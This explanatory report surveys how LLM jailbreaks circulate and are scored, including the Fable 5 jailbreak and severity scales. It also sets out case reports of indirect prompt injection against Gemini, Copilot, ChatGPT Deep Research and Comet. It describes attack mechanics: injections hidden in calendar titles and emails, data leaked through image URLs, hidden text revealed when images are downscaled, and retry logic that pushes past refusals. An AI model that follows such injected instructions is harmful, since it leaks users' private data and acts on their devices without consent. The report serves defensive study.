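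The simulation only roughly approximates real use. Each of the 76 jailbreaks appears about 40 times on average, with a different forbidden request each time. The researchers also ignored votes cast before a jailbreak's peak day, so the data can't show how fast a new one spreads. They assumed attackers don't know about the detector, although the Discord users who asked for secrecy were plainly worried about detection. An attacker who tested prompts against the detector would probably make it outdated sooner.

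### Reddit's ban and X's new terms

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen's team collected its posts. It had more than 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit banned it. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reported that the ban notice cited Rule 8, which usually concerns interference with the normal use of Reddit. The notice didn't specify the interference.

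Users of a Reddit forum had been exchanging ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothing in photographs of women, according to a WIRED report relayed by The Star (2025). A Reddit spokesperson told WIRED that the site's rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media and that Reddit had banned the forum. The Shopifreaks newsletter item *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) names r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the forums involved. The ban is well attested, but it isn't clear that Reddit objects to jailbreaking itself, since a forum that shared text jailbreaks and avoided altered photographs might not break the same rule.

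PiunikaWeb also reported that X's new terms of service, in force from 15 January 2026, forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and that X can close the accounts of people who break them. This rule concerns what users do to X's systems and, as PiunikaWeb describes it, doesn't clearly cover a post that advertises a jailbreak for another company's model.

Neither measure has a published before-and-after count. PiunikaWeb wrote, without giving numbers, that former Reddit users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. If so, the ban made jailbreaks harder for newcomers to find and for outsiders to study. The banned forum had supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in the 2023 collection, with dates and public comments attached.

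### Sellers and the firms that watch them

Three companies that sell threat intelligence have described where jailbreaks now circulate. Such firms can see places that academic researchers seldom enter, but they profit when the threat looks serious, and they publish few counts that others could check.

Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, says in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on Telegram, a messaging service. He also says that people promote new techniques on X and link to Discord, but calls this "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". The article's only detailed example of a sale on Telegram involves data stolen from a company, not a jailbreak.

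ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, dated 16 June 2026, describes a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but listed no prices. Another user wrote on a criminal forum that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Anthropic's two newest models at the time, though one forum user claimed to have got around the system prompt of Fable 5 within a day of its release.

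ZeroFox doesn't say in the report that it bought or tested any of these jailbreaks, and it warns in the scope note that it can't always verify its information independently. An advertisement doesn't prove that the product works or that anyone has paid for it. The claim about Fable 5 would be limited even if true, because someone can get around a system prompt without defeating the model's safety training or its classifiers.

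Bitsight covered a longer period, from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports jailbreak activity on forums, Telegram and the code-hosting site GitHub, and in direct messages and marketplace-like conversations. She acknowledges that much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work. Bitsight also found old prompts still in circulation, including a free ChatGPT jailbreak advertised since 2023. Old prompts sold today are probably worthless, given how badly the 2023 prompts did against that year's last release of GPT-3.5.

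A jailbreak is also awkward to sell. Buyers want to see it work, but a seller who shows them the text has given it away, and any buyer can resell it. Each copy makes it more likely that the developer will find and block the jailbreak. Sellers can get around this by selling access to the jailbreak instead of its text. Shen and colleagues had already noticed users packaging a jailbreak with a model and offering the combination as a service, so that customers could use the prompt without handling it themselves.

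Finders also have few legal alternatives to selling, because most existing reporting channels are tied to overly broad non-disclosure agreements, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. None of these accounts shows how many finders sell for that reason, or how much they earn.

### Copying, rewriting and automatic search

According to Stevens, users are moving from single prompts to repeatable procedures. These include obfuscation, which disguises the wording of a request, and model routing, which selects the model that receives it. With retry logic, a program tries again after a refusal. This removes most of the labour from repeated attempts, and the program continues past the two or three refusals that might make a person give up.

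Automatic methods can also produce jailbreaks that look unlike anything people have posted. Piet and colleagues tested their weekly retrained detector on jailbreaks made with AutoDAN and with GCG, which optimises a string of text. The detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful response.

Their second defence, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does, regardless of what it looks like. When a model gives a harmful response, another model separates the suspected jailbreak from the forbidden request. The system then attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other forbidden requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the responses cover at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the prompt as a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It was less accurate than the retrained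 detector on ordinary human-written jailbreaks, and it acts only after the model has produced something harmful.

These results show that automatically produced prompts would defeat a detector trained on shared prompts, but they don't show how many attackers use them. Piet and colleagues left optimised attacks out of their main dataset because they considered them costly, dependent on expertise, and less common. They made that judgement in 2025, and attackers now have more capable models to help them.

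Real conversations offer some evidence against a rapid rise in the sophistication of jailbreaks. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than 2 million conversations from jailbreaking communities and general chatbots, using measures such as vocabulary and how far a text can be compressed. They found that jailbreak attempts weren't significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. Shen and colleagues had found that posted jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts and were growing longer, but a longer text isn't necessarily more complex. Length also had no statistically significant relationship with success.

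Recent tests suggest that much of the work of making jailbreaks still starts from copied material. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in 2026, notes that some of its successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories that a person could find with about fifteen minutes of searching. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 for the weakest model to more than $14,000 for the two strongest, for which the testers found none. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker, so an expert might spend less.

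Specialists had more success in earlier tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's testers had broken every system they examined, though the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's result, which concerned a hypothetical low-effort attacker with less skill than the institute's testers, and the tests probably covered different models.

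As jailbreaks take more work to find, finding new ones should matter more to attackers who target the strongest models, since old prompts no longer work there. Everyone else should be more inclined to copy, which saves hours of work. People who find a working jailbreak have more reason to keep it quiet or charge for it. The public forums may then become a worse guide to what the best-equipped attackers can do, even while they keep supplying the components.

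Copying jailbreaks and producing new ones partly overlap. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT produced new jailbreaks by rewriting shared prompts that had been blocked. A copied prompt with slight changes may still work on weakly defended models, but against the best-defended ones, the ability to keep generating and testing variants probably matters more than any single prompt. No published count shows how many real attacks use copied prompts and how many use newly generated ones.

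### Whether image jailbreaks circulate

This question can't be answered from the 2023 measurements, because Shen's and Piet's teams both studied text prompts. One of Shen's datasets did come from pictures on Twitter and Reddit, but these were images of text that had already been converted back into words. None of its 50 prompts was a jailbreak.

The clearest evidence of a community working with pictures comes from reports of users trading prompts and techniques for making a model alter photographs of women. The users uploaded photographs, and the harm came from the edited images the model produced. The reports don't describe pictures designed to get a model past its safety training.

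Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a prompt that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures also worked on Grok, although the prompt never explicitly asked for such content. The security firm Mindgard found this and showed Axios the prompt. The finding is evidence that the same wording can work on two companies' products, but not that the prompt was circulating.

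People may share image jailbreaks less than text ones. Anyone can paste a text prompt into a chat and change a few words when it stops working. An optimised image usually fails on models other than the one it was made for, and a website that resizes or compresses uploads may damage the pixel pattern it depends on. Pictures with readable content, such as lettering or a visual cipher, should survive reposting better. But each usually carries only one request, so the instructions or program for making them would be more useful to share.

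If image jailbreaks spread in that form, a search for suspicious pictures would miss most of them. Researchers would have to collect the accompanying text and code, then test whether the resulting images work better than the same request in words. Stevens's forecast mentions images as one place where a future attacker might hide instructions, but she does not report that Bitsight saw people trading such images.

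## Case report: the Fable 5 jailbreak and the attempt to grade severity

In June 2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic, led the US government to restrict the model. Amazon researchers had described the jailbreak in a private report, and nobody had sold it or posted it on a forum. The researchers gave the model source code and typed requests rather than images. The dispute that followed was about how to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, which is the same problem for image attacks.

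### How the model went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work.

Much of what happened next is known only from unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night and shared its researchers' report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then cited a national security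 threat, without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to a statement by Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced. It used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a short message every minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

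The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report to appraise, and she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her. In a post that Willison quotes, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

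A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so Fable 5 had refused a task under one description and done much of it under another. Moussouris considers the second response correct. She argues that defenders need a model that repairs code and tests the repair, and that developers can't remove that ability without making the model worse at both.

### The arguments over the shutdown

The administration worried that Fable 5 might be able to do more than the report had demonstrated. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. An official told Axios that other models did not raise this concern because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said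 the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. White House AI adviser David Sacks presented the controls as temporary, writing that he hoped Anthropic would fix the issue and Fable would return (Windows Report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*).

Independent testing gave some reason to doubt the safeguards. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't claim that officials relied on this finding.

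Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, it also objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

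The comparison with weaker models comes only from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back. Moussouris's description makes it plausible, since many models can spot known or planted flaws. She also told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. But while the comparison shows that the outputs in the report were ordinary, it doesn't show how much more the same rewording could have extracted, because the researchers had apparently given the model easy targets. A more direct test would be to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

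The claim that the jailbreak threatened national security also comes only from an interested party. According to CNAS, officials called Amazon a "highly credible trusted partner", but that describes the source rather than its evidence. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told them. The number of jailbreaks is also disputed. CNAS refers to researchers at Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one jailbreak.

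### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, on the security site Resilient Cyber, reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that in its post.

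FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in tests that used 1,500 attacks on each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The results appeared four weeks after Fable 5's return, so they probably apply to the revised safeguards. The results would also have excluded a jailbreak like Amazon's, because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

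The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and places the Amazon technique inside it. So Anthropic blocked a technique it judged to be routine defensive work, which is close to what Moussouris had warned against.

Anthropic has since tried to separate attackers from defenders by checking who they are. In October it expanded a program that blocks fewer requests from approved security professionals, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports. Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated cyber operations with five tries at each. With ordinary access, the classifiers blocked all 50 tries at the first prompt. With the access meant for defenders, 4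 tries succeeded, and with that meant for authorised attack testers, 34 did. The model was the same each time, so the classifiers account for almost all of the difference in results. This supports the administration's premise that a great deal depends on the classifiers, though not its view of the Amazon report.

### How the severity scale works

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, written with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic had argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response. The scale covers only cyberattacks and scores each jailbreak on four axes.

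| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (G) | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth (B) | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization (W) | How little effort and skill with language models a working attack takes | Skilled prompting, many retries | Works on the first or second try |
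| Discoverability (D) | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Already public |

The scorer adds the four numbers and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. With f for the conversion from total to level, the rules are:

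if G = 0, level = CJS-0

if G > 0, level ≥ f(G + B + W + D)

Without the first rule, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still get a high total. For example, a prompt that anyone can find online and that makes a model recite attacks from beginners' tutorials could score highly on breadth, ease and discoverability. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes one of Anthropic's examples at CJS-0, a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

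The second rule has an inequality because reviewers may raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic allows increases because the four scores can underestimate real danger. A narrow technique might expose one disastrous flaw, a jailbreak might have no quick fix, or several minor findings might be worse in combination. The ban on reductions stops a developer from using its discretion to downplay an awkward result. However, a developer can end the process earlier by scoring the capability gain at zero, so the ban protects little unless somebody else checks that score.

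### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library used by much Java software. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find this flaw, and scores the jailbreak at different dates.

The example assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell in December 2021, so the capability gain is large. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. Reviewers could then raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

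Suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker no longer gains anything from it. G is therefore 0, and the scoring stops at CJS-0 even though the model behaved the same way.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models matched all its results. An official who believed the rewording could reach flaws only Mythos finds would score it higher. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but it narrows it to whether the rewording can reach such flaws, which testers could check.

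When a moving baseline includes other AI models, a jailbreak of Fable 5 scores lower if attackers can get the same help from a poorly protected rival, because the jailbreak gains them less. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a misleading measure of the danger from AI models in general, because scores could fall as more companies' safeguards got worse.

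### What the history of CVSS suggests

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, regardless of what tools attackers have. Log4Shell's base score is still 10, although the corresponding jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0.

Resilient Cyber warns that organisations misused CVSS by scheduling repairs according to severity scores. A severe flaw may be one that nobody exploits, on a machine that outsiders can't reach. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision procedure called SSVC. The article argues that Anthropic's scale has a similar weakness, since the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It also objects to AI companies maintaining the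 scale others use to judge their models, and would prefer an industry body such as OWASP to do it. Its author helped found OWASP's competing scoring project, AIVSS, but the objection holds regardless. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* raised a similar concern, though it agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor.

Shortly before Anthropic's draft appeared, CNAS proposed a government process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. This would give the capability-gain score an independent source, which Anthropic's draft lacks.

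### The industry version of November 2026

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The table matches the framework's four factors, as Kumari lists them in *Explained*, with Anthropic's and those CNAS proposed.

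| What is scored | Anthropic, July | Frontier Model Forum, November | CNAS, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | – |
| Effort to obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in single exchanges, conversations or long agent tasks | – | – | Depth |

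The forum scores each factor from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain also acts as a floor and a ceiling for the rest. If the scores were simply added, a small gain with top marks for everything else could equal a large gain with low marks. The ceiling limits this. The forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that it is a matter for ordinary policies and security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Anthropic still describes its own scale as an early draft.

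Neither version addresses the complaint about companies grading themselves. Only the CNAS proposal includes depth, the factor closest to Resilient Cyber's point about agents.

### Could a severity score set a price?

Anthropic already uses its scale to measure the impact of techniques that outsiders report through its program on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. Engineers have little to check in a jailbreak report, which has kept jailbreaks out of other bounties. The scale helps because engineers can run the same task on other models and see whether the jailbreak produced anything new.

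Paying bounties by the total score would create bad incentives, though. A technique that a finder spends months developing and reports confidentially gets zero for discoverability, while one that is already online gets full marks. That makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, since a public technique is more urgent, but it would mean paying more for a jailbreak that had already been posted. A bounty would have to leave discoverability out or reverse its scoring.

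The moving baseline would also make payments unpredictable. If another company released a more capable model while engineers were still checking a report, the finder could lose the reward. Fixing the baseline at the date of submission would solve this.

0DIN, which also scores reported jailbreaks, uses a formula with no such baseline. The score runs from 0 to 10. Up to 2.5 points depend on the share of vendors affected, 1.5 on the share of models, 3 on the share of forbidden subjects that the jailbreak works on, and 3 on fidelity, meaning how much of the prohibited content the output contains. In the worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak affects 60% of vendors and 70% of models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. Its points, in the same order, are:

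1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

0DIN's formula raises a jailbreak's score if it also works on other companies' models, while Anthropic's scale lowers the score if other models can do the same work. A finder could roughly estimate a report's value under 0DIN's formula before sending it, but the formula would also reward a widely effective jailbreak whose output was available in textbooks.

A low-severity report can still be valuable to a company. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon report would have scored CJS-0 and earned nothing under a strict price list. Yet it led Anthropic to retrain a classifier, and the government's reaction to it kept Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

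## Case reports: injections found in deployed assistants

Researchers still dispute how useful the Amazon jailbreak is to an attacker, but an indirect injection usually has a visible result, such as switching on a device. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on live products from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, using hostile instructions in calendar invitations, emails, links, comments and pictures. The companies have fixed many of these flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones in the same products, sometimes through the same type of content.

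### Calendar invitations that controlled a home

Anyone who knows a person's email address can often add text to that person's calendar by sending an invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used this to attack Google's Gemini assistant, writing instructions into the title of an invitation and sending it to one of their own accounts. Gemini read the title, along with the rest of the calendar, only when the account holder asked about upcoming events.

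Gemini had a safeguard against this kind of attack. A coordinating model passes tasks to separate agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home, and only the coordinator can start an agent, so a hijacked Calendar agent can't switch on the heating by itself. But the Calendar agent's answer to the coordinator included the attacker's event title, which contained an instruction to wait until the user replied with something ordinary, such as "thanks". When the user did, the coordinator started the Google Home agent.

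In this way the researchers turned on a boiler, switched on lights and opened windows. On Android phones, they also got Gemini to open other apps, including a Zoom call that streamed video of the user and a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. In another test, Gemini sent the titles of six meetings to a server the researchers controlled. Some of the attacks also worked through the subject line of an email.

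The paper counts 14 attack scenarios, but not all of them rest on new experiments. For disinformation, the researchers rely on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they describe a self-spreading email worm only as something an attacker could build from the other parts. They rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse. (The paper gives the share as 73%, apparently because its table lists the video call twice.)

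The attack also depends on the target's Google Calendar settings. Users can choose to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond, and the researchers assumed that most people keep the default. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which sorts such attacks into the stages used for conventional malware, notes that the instructions take effect only if Gemini retrieves the event, which isn't guaranteed. In the version it analyses, the Zoom call, the attacker also had no way to send further commands.

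Nassi and colleagues reported the flaws through Google's bounty program on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to fix them and deployed new defences before the paper appeared in August. In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but thanked the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". That description is hard to reconcile with videos of the attacks working on the live product, unless Google meant only that nobody had used them against a real victim.

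Five months later, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack on Gemini through Google Calendar. This time the instructions were in the invitation's description (The Hacker News, 2026). Gemini reads titles, times, attendees and descriptions to answer questions about a user's schedule (Security Boulevard, *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats*, 2026), so a routine question could set off the attack. Gemini then created a new event that leaked summaries of the victim's private meetings (SecurityWeek, *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*).

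Miggo's attack used the calendar both to deliver the injection and to extract data. A filter that looks for suspicious web links would have had nothing to remove, because the stolen data left in an ordinary calendar event. Android Authority reports that Google has since added protections against this attack too.

### Emails and links that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for businesses, can search an employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal this data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

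The email had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. They also made the email long and covered many workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

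When an employee asked such a question, Copilot read the email together with the company's own documents. It then followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive information it could see into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot couldn't send email, but the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and that request could carry the stolen data to the attacker because it included the image's full address.

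Two further defences should have stopped this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common way. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted this Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

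EchoLeak is a text injection, although accounts of it often mention images. The attack used an image only to get data out, and the image's contents didn't matter.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question. The 2025 calendar attack needed similarly ordinary behaviour from the victim, but Nassi's team classed it as between zero-click and one-click. The label therefore depends partly on whether researchers count normal use of the assistant as an action by the victim.

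Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the attack extracted the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. It also kept running after the user closed the chat.

In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* showed that a link could also be used to attack the business version of Copilot. The link opened Copilot's search page with the attacker's instructions already in the search field, and Copilot carried them out with the employee's full access to mail, meetings and files. Marking emails and documents as untrusted would probably not have helped, because the instructions were in the field meant for the user's own request.

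SearchLeak also used an image address to get the data out. Microsoft had added a filter that turned image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, had already requested the image. The approved domains included Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address. EchoLeak, which Microsoft had fixed more than a year earlier, had also let data out through a trusted Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses.

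A related flaw affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and can read a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack, called ShadowLeak, in which an email contained visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might not see it in its own network logs.

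### Why the user and the model can see different pictures

A picture can carry instructions into an assistant if it contains text that the model can read but the user doesn't notice. For example, an attacker can make the text appear only after the assistant has shrunk the picture.

Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Fitting a picture of 3,584 by 3,584 pixels into Gemma 3's 896 by 896, for example, requires reducing each block of 16 pixels to one. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, so the shrunken picture depends on only about 6% of the original. A person looking at the original sees mostly the pixels that are discarded.

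Suppose 15 pixels in a block are black (brightness 0) and one is grey (brightness 160 out of 255). The block's average brightness is 10, so it looks almost black. If the software keeps only the grey pixel, the block's brightness becomes 160. Many such blocks can form letters that were not visible before. More elaborate methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, which an attacker can exploit in a similar way.

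Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applies this to several products. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a command-line version of Gemini. The program showed no preview of the shrunken picture, which contained instructions to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The assistant followed them without asking for approval because the researchers had connected it to the automation service Zapier with a default configuration that approved every action in advance.

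The security firm also got hidden instructions through to Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, showed the full-size picture on screen while the model received a shrunken version, so a user checking the screen would not have seen the image the model received.

Before chat assistants existed, researchers used image-scaling attacks against image classifiers, where the hidden content changed the label assigned to the picture. With an assistant, the hidden content can be a command in plain language.

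Unlike an optimised image, written text works on any model that can read it. The attacker still has to know how the product shrinks pictures, because the right image depends on the resizing method and even on the software that implements it. Trail of Bits worked out these details for each product by sending it test patterns. The firm also published a tool for making the attack images, which saves later attackers some of that work.

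Text can also go unnoticed without any shrinking. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib attacked Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity that lets users ask about screenshots of a page. They put text on a page in a colour that barely stood out from the background. The user and the model had the same image, but only the model could easily read all of it. Comet treated the text as commands, which could make it use its browser tools. The danger depends on where the user is signed in, since an AI browser can act in her email or bank account without her entering a password again.

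In a third kind of case, the instructions appear in the frames of a video. The security blog Embrace The Red described such an attack on Google AI Studio in 2024, in which a video made the product leak data through an image URL.

In the scaling and screenshot demonstrations, the user had to give the picture to the assistant, whereas Copilot retrieved the EchoLeak email without the user pointing to it. Relying on the user makes an image attack harder to aim at a particular person, but it isn't much of an obstacle for someone who can post pictures where many people will see them. The prominent cases of 2026, from Miggo and Varonis, used text, so the evidence for image-borne injection in deployed products still comes mainly from 2024 and 2025. Trail of Bits has extended the idea beyond pictures. The description of its talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling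 Against Production AI Systems* (2025), mentions audio conversion as another step where the user's version and the model's version can differ.

### What Google is said to have rejected

Companies don't accept every injection as a security flaw. YouTube Studio, which video creators use to manage their channels, has an AI assistant that answers questions about viewers' comments. A researcher found that instructions in a comment could change the assistant's answer. The site traeai has a copy of the researcher's first-person account.

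The creator could trigger this by clicking one of YouTube Studio's suggested prompts, without typing a question. The click sent the comments to the assistant, and content chosen by the attacker appeared in the response. According to the researcher, Google replied that this "required social engineering" and was not a security bug, and that it would not track the issue. The researcher disputed the decision.

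Social engineering means manipulating a person into doing something that helps the attacker. Clicking a button that YouTube provides hardly fits that description, so the researcher has a good argument about how the attack starts. But the attack described in the post ends with text on the creator's screen. To do further harm, that text would have to persuade her to visit a fraudulent site or give up a password, which is social engineering. Google's reply makes more sense if Google was judging this last step.

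Nassi's team gave phishing through Gemini a lower likelihood score than their other attacks because it relies on the victim entering her details. They still rated its overall risk as very high, since people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a stranger's email. By that reasoning, an attacker's text would also be a serious risk in an answer from YouTube's own tool.

The researcher is the only source for Google's side of the YouTube case, so it isn't clear how much of the attack Google's staff reproduced or whether they later changed their minds. The table compares this case with the other main ones.

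| Case | Way in | What set it off | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and smart-home devices | Calendar invitation or email | A question about events or email, then an ordinary reply | Reported February 2025, new defences by August |
| Gemini and private meetings | Calendar invitation | A routine question about the schedule | Fixed by January 2026 |
| EchoLeak | Email | A question to Copilot | Rated critical, fixed in May 2025 |
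| Reprompt | Link | One click | Reported August 2025, fixed by 13 January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link | One click | Rated critical, fixed by June 2026 |
| Comet screenshots | Faint text on a web page | A screenshot taken by the user | No fix listed when the researchers published in October 2025 |
| YouTube Studio | Comment | A click on a suggested prompt | Reportedly not accepted as a security bug |

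The dates for Reprompt come from Windows Central. Nearly five months is a long time for a flaw that takes one click to exploit, though the dates don't show how long Microsoft spent on the repair.

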